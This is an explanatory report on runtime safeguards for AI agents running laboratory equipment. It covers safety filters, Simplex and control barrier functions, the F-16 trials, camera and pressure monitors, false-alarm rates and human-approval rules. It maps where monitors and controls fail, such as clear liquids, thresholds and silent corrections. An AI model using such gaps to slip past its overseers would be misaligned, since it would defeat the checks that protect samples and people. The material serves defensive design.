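Most preflight checks either let a command run or refuse it. Once a process is under way, a refusal leaves the previous command in force, so a heater that is already on stays on. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed, where refusing to steer causes a crash.

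Trusted editing avoids this problem in software, because the edited action still takes effect. The nearest physical counterpart is a safety filter that can change commands as well as pass or block them, unlike the trapped-ion filter, which can only pass or block. It usually computes from the machine's current state, the proposed command, and a model that predicts what the command will do. It doesn't need to interpret the agent's reasoning, so it can treat an AI agent like a human operator. F-16 fighter pilots have flown with such a filter since 2014.

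### Staying where a rescue is still possible

A filter has to ensure that a system can stay within its limits, not just that it is within them now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but nothing can prevent the collision. The filter therefore has to keep the car in the safe set, the smaller set of states from which the brakes can still stop it in time.

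If the brakes slow a car by *a* metres per second every second, its stopping distance at speed *v* is *v*²/(2*a*). At 20 metres per second with *a* = 5, that is 40 metres, so the car is in the safe set 50 metres from the wall but not 30 metres from it. The edge of the safe set is the point of no return. As with an overheating vessel, its position depends on how strong the available correction is.

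### Handing over to a simpler controller

An older design called Simplex switches between two controllers. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers developed it for process control about 20 years earlier. An advanced controller does the normal work and may be a neural network or another program too complicated to verify. A baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify in advance. A decision module, also verified, chooses between them. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

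Before each command, the decision module works out where the command would take the system. If the baseline controller could still keep the system safe from there, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

The module also needs a safety margin, because the system keeps changing between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set this margin from the fastest possible rate of change and the time between checks. For example, if a vessel can warm by at most 4 °C per minute and the module checks every 30 seconds, the baseline controller should take over at least 2 °C below the temperature limit.

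The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, follows this design with a human pilot as the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

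The system waits until almost the last moment to intervene. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From this, the developers concluded that a rescue shouldn't annoy pilots if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. One pilot said that a single unnecessary rescue would probably make pilots turn the system off.

Simplex protects only against faults in the advanced controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the system is safe only if the baseline controller and the decision module run correctly. If all three components share a computer, one crash can disable them all. *S3A* describes a version that moves the baseline controller and the decision module to a separate chip, for much the same reason that process plants keep their safety systems separate.

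Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the baseline controller. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the system can simulate each new backup plan before relying on it. If a new plan fails the test, the system still has the last plan that passed.

A good backup plan may be harder to find for a laboratory than for an aircraft. An aircraft can usually recover from a dive by levelling its wings and climbing. Switching off the heater is often a reasonable backup for a heated vessel, but there may be no simple way to save the sample in a half-finished synthesis. Control may also jump back and forth between the main and backup controllers near the edge of the safe set, which can wear out motors and valves.

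### Choosing the closest safe command

A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe set with a function *h* of the system's state *x*. The function is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a temperature limit, *h* can simply be the number of degrees left. The filter allows a command only if

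rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, with a positive constant γ. The system may then approach the edge, but only at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. At the edge itself, it may not go any further.

Many commands may meet this condition, and the filter sends the one closest to the agent's request. It finds this command by minimizing ‖*u* − *u*_agent‖², the squared distance between the command *u* and the agent's request *u*_agent. A safe request passes unchanged because its distance from itself is zero.

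*Safe-SDL* proposes this method for laboratory equipment, including robot arms and reactors. As an invented example, suppose a vessel is at 70 °C, its limit is 80 °C and the room is at 20 °C. The vessel loses 0.01 of the temperature difference every minute. If the heater adds *u* °C per minute, the temperature *T* rises at a rate of

*u* − 0.01 × (*T* − 20)

Here *h* = 80 − *T*. With a filter constant of 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 0.1 × (80 − *T*) per minute. The heating is therefore limited to

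*u* ≤ 0.01 × (*T* − 20) + 0.1 × (80 − *T*)

At 70 °C, the maximum heating rate is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 °C per minute. The filter cuts a request for 3 °C per minute to 1.5 and leaves a request for 1 unchanged.

| Temperature | Heating that balances the loss | Extra heating allowed | Maximum heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 0.3 °C/min | 3.0 °C/min | 3.3 °C/min |
| 60 °C | 0.4 °C/min | 2.0 °C/min | 2.4 °C/min |
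| 70 °C | 0.5 °C/min | 1.0 °C/min | 1.5 °C/min |
| 80 °C | 0.6 °C/min | 0 | 0.6 °C/min |

At 80 °C, the filter lets the heater replace only the heat the vessel loses, so the temperature stops rising. If the agent keeps requesting 3 °C per minute from 70 °C, the vessel reaches 76.3 °C after ten minutes and 78.6 °C after twenty. Without the filter, it would pass 80 °C after about four minutes.

The constant also affects when the filter intervenes. With a constant of 0.1, it starts to reduce a request for 3 °C per minute at about 53 °C. With a constant of 1, it starts at about 78 °C, which gives the agent more freedom but requires the equipment to respond faster near the limit. *Safe-SDL* warns that a high constant can call for larger corrections than real equipment can make.

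### Testing a filter on a fighter jet

A related filter has worked on a full-size aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16 during five flights in September 2024. Instead of looking for the closest safe command, their filter mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

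When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. λ rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set. The backup was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area.

The filter completed all 14 test scenarios and kept the aircraft above 18,700 feet and out of the forbidden area, even though the pilot repeatedly tried to break these limits. This is strong evidence that a filter can correct a determined operator on fast, dangerous equipment, at least when engineers understand the equipment as well as they understand an F-16. The tests used a human pilot, but the filter would treat an AI's commands the same way.

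The flights also revealed two weaknesses. The forces on the aircraft exceeded their limits by fractions of a *g*, because the filter capped the command rather than the force and used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. Capping a heater's setting would likewise not guarantee that the temperature stays below a limit. The aircraft also bobbed up and down as λ changed when the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but they chose not to. A robot arm that moved like that might spill an open beaker it was carrying.

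Other research suggests that these side effects aren't specific to aircraft. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (Lawan, Carrasco and Su, 2026) shows that a filter can make a system unstable by switching on and off, even if the system is stable both with and without the correction. It also gives a test for ruling this out, but only for linear systems with one limit. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a filter can leave a system stuck in a safe but useless position. For example, a robot arm reaching for a plate behind a bottle might stop in front of the bottle and stay there.

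### What the guarantee takes for granted

The mathematical guarantee applies to the model of the equipment. Suppose a reaction in the heated vessel adds 1 °C per minute and nobody included it in the model. The filter still reduces the heating as the temperature rises, and at about 87 °C it turns the heater off completely. But the vessel keeps warming towards 120 °C, because the reaction produces more heat than the vessel loses. (A real reaction would usually speed up as well.)

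Correcting the model wouldn't be enough in this case. At 80 °C, the vessel loses 0.6 °C per minute and the reaction adds 1 °C, so the temperature rises by 0.4 °C per minute even with the heater off. The filter would need a cooler to control. *Safe-SDL* states the underlying assumption that the available controls have enough influence on whatever has to stay safe. If the controls are too weak, Ames and colleagues suggest a smaller safe set, containing only states from which a known rescue would work. For this vessel, that could mean never starting the reaction without cooling.

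Faulty sensors can also undermine the guarantee. If the thermometer reads 5 °C too low, the vessel can settle at 84.5 °C even though the filter works as intended. Auto GCAS must not start a rescue if a system it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation system it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The filter also has to recalculate often. A heating rate of 1.5 °C per minute is safe at 70 °C, but if nothing updates the command for 15 minutes, the vessel reaches about 84 °C. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that the theory assumes continuous control, whereas an agent sends separate commands. It recommends running the filter close to the equipment, on dedicated hardware with verified software, so that the filter can keep adjusting a command after the agent has sent it.

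Engineers can allow for some errors by making the filter more cautious. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to disturbances the model leaves out. Ames and colleagues add that if an error pushes the system past the limit, the same condition drives it back. In the heating example without a reaction, the filter would allow only 0.15 °C per minute at 85 °C, much less than the vessel loses.

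The filter can also allow for uncertainty about how a reaction will behave. If the reaction might add as much as 0.5 °C per minute, the filter can subtract 0.5 from every maximum in the table. This works only if someone can estimate the worst case, which is difficult for a reaction that nobody has run before.

### From written rules to automatic corrections

Most laboratory safety rules are written in manuals as ordinary sentences rather than equations. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates such rules into runtime monitors, which are programs that check a robot's actions while it works.

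A language model turns each rule into six fields: the type of rule, the substances involved, the condition to check, the actions it applies to, the severity, and the response. Ordinary software then builds a monitor from these fields and rejects any translation it can't use. For example, a rule against mixing two chemicals becomes a monitor that activates whenever the robot is about to pour, transfer or mix. If the destination already contains the other chemical, the monitor blocks the action. No language model runs during the experiment.

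LabGuard can pass, modify or block an action, depending on the rule. The modifications that Yang and colleagues describe in detail concern movement. The system limits each of the robot's joints to 80% of its maximum speed and steers it away from the end of its range. They based this on control barrier functions but don't solve the full optimization problem or claim the guarantees that come with it.

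In their best-known result, unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% of simulated runs, with monitors running in both cases. A small language model translated the rules, without special training in the first case and with training and some extra software in the second. A program that only searched the rules for patterns did better than the untrained model, at 34.2%. The comparison shows that good translation matters, but it doesn't measure the benefit of having monitors.

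Two other tests did include a version without LabGuard:

| Measure | Without LabGuard | With LabGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous scenarios caught, out of 70 | 7 | 41 |
| Successful pours | 10% | 40% |
| Safety violations per pouring attempt | 2.8 | 0.6 |

Yang and colleagues replayed the scripted scenarios to see what the monitors would catch. Even with rules that people had translated correctly, the monitors caught only 54 of the 70. The other 16 needed kinds of monitors that LabGuard doesn't have, such as one that tracks heat-producing reactions. This gap is serious for a chemistry laboratory because an undetected reaction of that kind can destroy much more than a sample.

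For the pouring test, the researchers chose a weak robot controller and deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour. The movement filter alone produced most of the improvement, raising the success rate to 30% and lowering violations to 0.9 per attempt. The test suggests that corrections can help a robot finish its task as well as protect it, but most pours still failed.

In ordinary simulated tasks, LabGuard intervened in less than 0.5% of steps and didn't reduce the success rate of any task. On a task that involved heating a liquid, success rose from 33% to 47%. The monitors can look up what each container holds in the simulator, but in a real laboratory they would depend on records that may be wrong.

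### When a correction spoils the experiment

*Safe-SDL* argues that the smallest possible correction preserves "scientific intent". This is often true for movement, since a robot arm that moves more slowly still delivers the plate. The argument is much less convincing when the corrected quantity is part of the experiment.

Suppose an agent wants to know how the heating rate affects a material, and it tests 1, 2 and 3 °C per minute starting at 70 °C. The filter from the earlier example passes the first request and initially cuts the other two to 1.5 °C per minute. If nobody tells the agent about the cuts, it will probably conclude that heating at 3 °C per minute has the same effect as heating at 2. The vessel was never in danger, but the conclusion is wrong, and the agent may base its next experiments on it.

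Changing a dose without telling anyone causes the same problem. A smaller dose might protect the reactor perfectly and still make the results meaningless.

Some commands don't have a closest safe version. The filter can compare 3 °C per minute with 1.5 because both are numbers on the same scale, but "Add reagent A" is harder to correct. Half as much A may be close numerically but produce a completely different result, and there is no obvious way to measure how close reagent B is to reagent A.

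Pandya and colleagues trained one model as a filter for agents that act through text. It predicts whether an action would eventually lead to a failure and, if so, supplies a safer action. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the filter balanced safety and performance better than methods that only flag and block actions.

However, their filter chooses the action that it predicts will stay furthest from failure, rather than the one closest to the agent's request. In a laboratory, that might mean adding nothing, which could ruin the sample. The filter also learns its predictions from examples, so it lacks the guarantee of an exact solution.

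One published remedy is to record every change. LabGuard logs all its interventions, so an analyst can later see which runs differed from the plan and account for this in the analysis, though by then it is too late to save the sample. Auto GCAS also has to notify the pilot when a rescue begins and ends. Immediate notification would be valuable in a laboratory too, because an agent that knows about a correction can stop before it uses up more material.

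Checking the final result is a weaker safeguard. In CRUTD, the six-phase check from *Safe-SDL*, the system confirms at the end that the equipment has reached its target. If the target is a temperature just below the limit, a vessel that heated at half the requested rate still passes this check.

The other remedy is to block the action and let the agent make a new plan. The agent's plan then matches what the equipment will do, as it did with the slower catalyst addition in *Safe-SDL*. LabGuard's format allows a different response for each rule, so a laboratory could let the filter slow down a robot arm but block any dose that breaks a rule. Replanning takes time, and if the flask already contains a reacting mixture, the laboratory needs to know how long it can safely wait.

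## Can a monitor see a fault in time?

A filter can't correct a fault that nobody has detected. Some faults appear only while an operation is running, and runtime monitors can catch some of these. Monitoring a software agent mostly means reading a log of its actions, but in a laboratory the log records what the agent commanded, which may differ from what the equipment did. An alarm prevents harm only if it comes while a correction can still work.

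### What a log leaves out

The Opentrons OT-2 is a cheap liquid handler that many academic laboratories use. According to *AEGIS*, it has no sensor for the liquid in its tips and reports no errors beyond those in the Python program. If half the liquid stays in a tip, the log looks the same as after a successful run. In a self-driving laboratory, the bad measurement then influences the choice of the next experiment.

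A transcript of the agent's work has the same weakness. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes a camera at Tetsuwan Scientific that detected bubbles in a reagent tube. The project's announcement describes the agent finding a centrifuge on the network and sending it commands. Tetsuwan's account adds that the system messaged a person, who carried the plate to the centrifuge and back. Both accounts are true, but anyone investigating a spill or a mix-up would need to know that a person moved the plate.

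Recording video doesn't solve the problem by itself. Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* that the built-in camera on Opentrons' newer robot, the Flex, only sends images to a person or to storage. In the VERID experiment with the blocked tips, a person found the fault by watching the wells from the side, and a monitor has to do the same automatically for thousands of dispenses.

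### Judging a dispense from four pictures

Besides checking the protocol's code, *AEGIS* monitors the OT-2 with an ordinary webcam, which takes one picture per second against a black cardboard background. For each well, the monitor selects four pictures, which show the tip drawing liquid, carrying it, dispensing it and lifting away. It finds them by looking up when the robot completed each command. The robot's clock and the computer's typically differed by about 25 seconds, so the monitor has to correct for this first.

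A small image-recognition model finds the tip in each picture, and the software shrinks that part to 48 by 48 grey pixels. Four pictures give 9,216 numbers. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds 15 patterns that account for 97.7% of the variation among 26 normal dispenses. The monitor rebuilds each new sequence *x* from these patterns as closely as it can. If the rebuilt version is *x̂*, the anomaly score is

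‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

or the squared distance between the two. A tip with dye left in it should get a high score, because the normal sequences contained nothing like it. The method needs no examples of faults, so it might also detect some that nobody thought to list.

The developers tested the monitor on 36 planted faults and 26 normal dispenses, all on plates not used to train it. It reached an average precision of 0.89, which measures how well its scores rank faulty wells above normal ones. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random ranking would score about 0.58, because 58% of the wells were faulty.

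To raise an alarm, the monitor also needs a threshold. The developers set it from the first normal well on each plate, which left 10 normal wells for the test. The monitor caught 23 of the 36 faults and wrongly flagged 6 of the 10 normal wells, so its F1 score was

2 × 23 ÷ (2 × 23 + 6 false alarms + 13 missed faults) = 0.71

This score overstates the monitor's performance. A monitor that flagged every well would have scored 0.88, because so many of the wells were faulty. This one flagged 64% of the faulty wells and 60% of the normal ones, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a fault. However, ten normal wells are too few to measure the false-alarm rate reliably, and the average precision suggests that the scores do contain useful information. The weak point is probably the threshold, because the scores of normal wells can double from one session to the next as the lighting and camera settings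 change.

Large faults were easier to detect. The monitor caught all three dispenses that left three quarters of the liquid in the tip, but only one of the three that left a quarter. It caught one of six air bubbles. With a smaller pipette, the F1 score fell to 0.47, because the tip covered too few pixels. More training examples didn't help.

### Planting faults in a live run

The live version of the monitor first scores six wells that should be normal. If a later well's score falls outside the range set by those six, the software sends the well's four pictures to Claude Opus 4.7. Claude assesses them from three points of view, as a sceptic, a routine checker and an expert. The robot pauses if Claude fails the well in any of the three assessments, but not because of an unusual score alone.

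The developers planted one fault in each run and repeated each test five times. They also tried a setting in which Claude checks every well after the first six.

| Planted fault | Caught when Claude checked only unusual wells | Caught when Claude checked every well |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
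| No liquid drawn, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip, red dye | 5 of 5 | Not run separately |

Checking every well caught all ten partial dispenses of dye, but a monitor that catches only 74% of such faults would have a 5% chance of catching ten in a row (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). For the tip that drew no liquid, the results in the two settings differ by a single run, which could easily be chance. *AEGIS* offers a plausible reason why Claude might struggle with this fault: after a dispense, a tip that never filled looks the same as one that emptied normally.

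The monitor can barely see water, because a clear liquid in a clear tip gives almost no contrast from the side. This is a serious gap, since many laboratory liquids are colourless. Claude had low confidence in the one water fault it caught, and the only false pause in the live tests also came from a normal well of water. A sharper camera would help only partly, so the developers suggest photographing the plate from above after the run.

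The monitor may also miss a fault that is present from the start. It treats the first six wells as normal, which still works if one of them is bad but not if several are. The default tip height in the VERID experiment could have affected those wells as much as the rest, in which case the monitor would have treated a blocked tip as normal.

Having Claude check every well of a 96-well plate costs about $10.33. *AEGIS* estimates $1.63 if Claude checks only the unusual wells, but this assumes that about 16% of wells are unusual, which may be too low. The normal range extends 0.7 times the median deviation on either side of the median, so at least half of the first six wells must fall outside it. If later wells vary as much, Claude would check at least half of them, at a cost of $5 or more per plate. Even $10 is little compared with losing a plate of patient samples.

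### Pressure sensors in costlier machines

Liquid handlers from Hamilton and Tecan that cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000 can measure the air pressure inside a pipette tip, which changes as the tip draws in liquid. Hamilton's system records this pressure over time for every pipetting channel and compares the curve with the range expected for that type of liquid. The pressure should fall further than usual if the tip is blocked and less than usual if it draws in air.

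The colour of the liquid doesn't affect the signal, so water should be no harder to monitor than dye. The signal is also available during the stroke, so in principle the machine can detect a failed draw before any liquid reaches the destination, whereas the webcam monitor waits until the dispense is over. *AEGIS* gives no error rates for these systems, so it is unclear how much more reliable they are in practice.

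A pressure curve doesn't identify the liquid either. If someone fills a trough with the wrong reagent and that reagent flows like the right one, the curve will look normal.

### Cameras on the deck and in the room

A misplaced plate or the wrong box of tips is visible before the run starts, when it is easy to fix. Qiu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a checker that uses a webcam to look for such mistakes on the Opentrons Flex. It divides the image into 14 regions, identifies what is in each, and compares the result with the protocol. This took about four seconds in the laboratory.

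In 29 pictures of a correctly prepared deck, the checker got 331 of 348 identifications right, or 95.1%. But each picture contains many objects, and the checker gave a false warning on at least 15 of the 29 pictures, mostly because it confused two similar aluminium blocks. Taking more pictures may not help, because in a further test with one combination of camera position and lighting, the checker misidentified a block in all 25 pictures.

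These tests mostly measured whether the checker recognizes a correct deck. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to measure how often it catches real mistakes. The checker also isn't connected to the robot's controller, so it is easy to install but can't stop anyone from starting a run.

Tecan's commercial equivalent, DeckCheck, compares a photograph of the deck with a stored one, and operators can likewise ignore its warnings. Tecan's manual lists differences that DeckCheck can't flag, including the wrong type of tip and a plate turned by 180 degrees. A plate turned this way still fits, but the robot will treat the sample in the last well as the one in the first.

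General-purpose models could in theory check a setup without special training. *From Sensing to Reasoning*, a 2025 benchmark, tested them on laboratory tasks, including judging from images whether a setup was ready. None exceeded 80% accuracy overall, although current models would probably do better.

Other systems monitor the room. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou et al., 2025) describes cameras that look for missing lab coats and for people lying on the floor in a laboratory at the University of Liverpool. Infrared cameras also measure the temperature at chosen places, such as a hotplate. If a reading exceeds a set limit (55 °C in the tests), the software messages staff and gives a vision-language model a map of the laboratory. The model chooses where to send the mobile robots to keep them away from the heat. Without such a system, the robots might keep working near a fire, and their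 lithium batteries could make it worse.

Chemist Eye was 97% accurate at spotting hazards and 95% accurate at deciding what to do about them. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues measured this in simulation, using recordings from the real laboratory, to avoid risking an accident. The result is promising for hazards that a person could see at a glance, but it is little evidence that the system could detect a reaction going wrong inside a closed vessel. A 5% error rate in decisions is also high when a wrong one could send a robot the wrong way during a fire.

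### Fifty false alarms for nine faults

Most dispenses in a working laboratory are normal, unlike those in a test with planted faults. As an invented example, suppose a robot makes 1,000 dispenses and 10 of them are faulty. A monitor catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the normal dispenses. It then raises

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms

990 × 0.05 ≈ 50 false alarms

Only about 15% of the alarms are real, even though 90% and 5% sound like good figures. Catching the tenth fault would barely change this. What matters most is the rate of false alarms:

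| Normal dispenses wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

If faults are rarer, an even smaller share of the same monitor's alarms are real. With one fault in 1,000 dispenses and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share is below 2%.

In its offline test, *AEGIS* caught 64% of faults and flagged 60% of normal wells. In a run of 1,000 wells with 10 faults, those rates would give about 6 true alarms and 594 false ones. The live version therefore has Claude look at the pictures before the robot pauses. A second check helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first, but here both checks use the same four pictures, so Claude can't recover a detail that the camera failed to capture.

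False alarms can also damage the experiment. If each of the 50 pauses lasts two minutes, the run takes 100 minutes longer, during which liquid evaporates from the open wells. People who see mostly false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously. A laboratory could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more faults. The right threshold depends on what a missed fault would destroy, so 50 pauses may be acceptable for irreplaceable samples but excessive for a plate of food colouring.

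### Faults that keep every machine within its limits

Some faults don't involve any abnormal action for a monitor to detect. Evaporation at plate edges, for example, caused about a third of the variation in Tetsuwan's 9,143 dispenses. The wells would have changed afterwards even if the robots had carried out every dispense perfectly. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that the tests covered 300 kinds of transfer and 1,508 measured conditions.

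If 5 microlitres of water evaporates from a well holding 100 microlitres, everything dissolved in it becomes about 5% more concentrated. An analyst who has only the commands might blame the pipette. A pressure sensor or a camera pointed at the tip wouldn't reveal the evaporation, because the liquid left the tip correctly.

Tetsuwan already knew that plates lose liquid at the edges, but was surprised by the size of the effect. As a precaution, many laboratories leave the 36 outer wells of a 96-well plate empty, losing more than a third of its capacity. Others use plates with water-filled evaporation reservoirs, which Thermo Fisher Scientific sells.

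Tetsuwan filled its wells to a constant volume beforehand, excluded bubbles from its measurements and dispensed in random order. Random order prevents one kind of transfer from always ending up at the edge of the plate or waiting longest, so evaporation is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of pipetting. The company says most of the work went into designing the experiments rather than the model of pipetting precision.

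Finding such a fault requires comparing many wells and knowing where each one was, when the robot filled it and how long it stood open. Keeping consistent records can be hard even for a published result. According to the essay, Tetsuwan's improved model beat the manufacturer's figures in 33 of 45 sessions in one account of the project and 31 in another.

### What an alarm can still save

The webcam monitor needs about 9.5 seconds after a failed dispense to issue a pause, four to collect the pictures and 5.5 for Claude to assess them. The robot then stops at the next suitable point in its program, on average 13.3 seconds after the fault. By then, the wrong amount of liquid is already in the well. The pause can still protect later wells if the fault would otherwise repeat across the plate.

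In the live tests, the robot threw away its tip after every well, which gave the monitor time to act. If a protocol uses the same tip for several wells, the robot may reach the next well in under five seconds and contaminate it before the monitor has finished.

| Monitor | When the result arrives | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deck checker from Qiu and colleagues | Before the run | Prevent the fault, if someone reads the warning |
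| Pressure sensor | While the tip draws liquid | Prevent a bad dispense, if the machine stops in time |
| Webcam monitor from *AEGIS* | About 10 seconds after the dispense | Save later wells |
| Comparison of wells after the run | Hours or days later | Explain the fault and correct or exclude data |

Detecting a fault after the run can still be useful. *AEGIS* describes a prototype that rechecks every well after the run with slower, stricter checks, and it found a partial dispense of water that the live monitor had missed. The sample is lost by then, but a researcher can discard the measurement before the agent bases another experiment on it.

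With a heat-producing reaction, the same alarm can prevent an accident or come too late, depending on the process safety time and on who or what responds. Suppose the hypothetical vessel in the earlier runaway example, which had its point of no return at 60 °C, holds 20 litres of a watery mixture, and an infrared camera raises an alarm at 55 °C. The vessel would then reach 60 °C in about two and a half minutes. An automatic valve could double the cooling in time, but a person who reads the message after three minutes would be too late to stop the reaction that way. The real margin would be smaller, because the camera measures the temperature of the outside of the vessel, which warms later than the contents. Chemist Eye moves the robots and alerts staff but doesn't control the cooling, so for this vessel it could limit the damage but not reliably prevent the runaway.

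## Which actions should wait for a person?

A person who responds to an alarm may be too late to prevent an operation, because it has already started. The person can still prevent it if the agent has to ask first, but reviewing every operation can take too long. AutoDNA's data storage demonstration took 11,382 hardware operations, and reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take about 95 hours. A laboratory therefore has to choose which actions wait for approval, and the published rules for choosing them differ considerably.

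### Four published rules

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software for running AI agents at large facilities. The Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley that produces X-rays, has an assistant based on it. Many agents choose one action at a time, which leaves few natural points for a person to step in before something costly or irreversible happens. Osprey writes out the complete plan before it uses any tool, and the user can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Any operation that changes the control system also needs a person's explicit approval, but analysis that only reads data doesn't.

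*Safe-SDL* describes plan approval as mandatory in Osprey, but Hellert and colleagues describe it as a setting that an operator can turn on with a short command. A facility that installs Osprey therefore still has to decide when to require plan approval.

Someone who sees the whole plan can notice conflicts between steps that they would miss if each step arrived as a separate request. However, the plan is written before there are any results, and many of the important choices in a self-driving laboratory depend on the first measurement. Osprey also handles some errors by retrying a limited number of times. Retrying is fine for a database query, but at Genentech a retry in the same well produced more foam. A person who approved the step "pipette the protein sample" might never have been asked about the second attempt.

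*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) bases its controls on the equipment rather than the agent's plan. It draws on several agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, whose control software gives each setting and reading, such as a motor's position, a named channel. The paper recommends a gateway that lets an agent read a chosen set of channels and write only to those its current task requires. It also recommends that other software limit how far and how fast the equipment may move, and that a person confirm consequential or irreversible actions. These recommendations are not a policy that the whole facility enforces.

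The gateway is a stronger safeguard than the confirmation step because it sits between the agent's computer and the control system, where a change to the agent's code can't remove it. The confirmation step runs in the software around the model and covers only commands that pass through that software. Someone also has to decide which actions count as irreversible. A list of channels isn't enough for this, because a pipette uses the same channel to dispense water and to use up the last of a tissue sample.

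Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded the laboratory AI project LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that the agent's instructions should include the sentence "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Nobody then has to foresee every dangerous action, because the rule covers anything the protocol leaves out.

How much an instruction to ask before departing from the protocol covers depends on how detailed the protocol is. "Repeat the measurement if the result is poor" could permit a great deal, whereas a protocol that lists every movement would require the agent to ask about a dropped pipette tip. The instruction also works only if the model notices that it is departing from the protocol, and Du and colleagues warn that instructions can't enforce the limits they describe. Models in the RoboHarm trials rarely refused once they had started, which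 gives some reason to worry because departures from a protocol tend to come up in the middle of a run.

*Safe-SDL* would let the rule change as the system builds up a record. It defines six levels of autonomy:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person controls everything and the AI gives advice |
| 1 | A person approves each step |
| 2 | The AI acts while a person watches continuously |
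| 3 | The AI acts alone within strict limits, with a person on standby |
| 4 | The AI acts alone for long periods, with occasional checks |
| 5 | The AI needs no people, which *Safe-SDL* considers out of reach at present |

A system moves from level 2 to level 3 after a number of operations without an incident, typically hundreds. If an incident occurs, the system drops back automatically and can't advance again until people have found the cause and checked the repair.

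Hundreds of operations without an incident are only weak evidence that an action is safe. If 300 independent operations produce no incidents, the incident rate is below about 1 in 100 with 95% confidence (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, AutoDNA's demonstration would have had about 114 incidents. A laboratory might accept this if each incident ruined a plate of dye, but not if one could injure someone. T2 Laboratories completed 174 batches before the one that destroyed it, although *Safe-SDL*'s rule would presumably have counted the overheating in its early batches as incidents.

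The record at level 2 also reflects the actions of both the agent and the person. If the person stopped the agent ten times just before something went wrong, the laboratory may have no incidents on file, even though the agent alone might have caused ten. Unless the laboratory counts those interventions, the record is little help in predicting what will happen when the person stops watching.

### Three pilots with different answers

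Three of the teams that tried Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard divided the decisions very differently, even though they used the same interface.

| Pilot | Decided by the agent | Decided by a person during the run | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | When to ask about stopping | Whether to stop | The reaction presumably continues |
| Carnegie Mellon | Whether to accept the result, and how to repeat the experiment | Nothing | The agent doesn't ask |
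| QuEra | Which laser settings to try, and which actions seemed risky | Whether to go ahead with the risky ones | The experiment waits |

At the University of Washington, the agent watches a curve that shows how much DNA a reaction has produced. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the agent recognizes the pattern and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent ends the reaction and cools the sample to 4 °C. Anthropic's announcement mentions that the agent halts the procedure at the right moment, but not that a person makes the decision.

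The agent at Carnegie Mellon had much more freedom. It rejected its dose-response curve and reran the experiment on a new plate at half the top concentration without asking anyone. The curve had flattened at high concentrations, so the fit was poor (R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, fell below 0.9). The team had designed the agent to make this decision, so it acted within its authority. An expert would probably have done the same, and there was little to gain from waiting for a person because the dye was harmless and there was a spare plate.

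The essay points out that the agent used three separate permissions to judge a measurement, consume a plate and change the experiment. The published account doesn't explain how the team set the limits of each. If the plate had held patient samples, judging the measurement would still have been harmless, but discarding the plate could have destroyed irreplaceable material. Changing the concentration range could also have spoiled a planned comparison with earlier runs.

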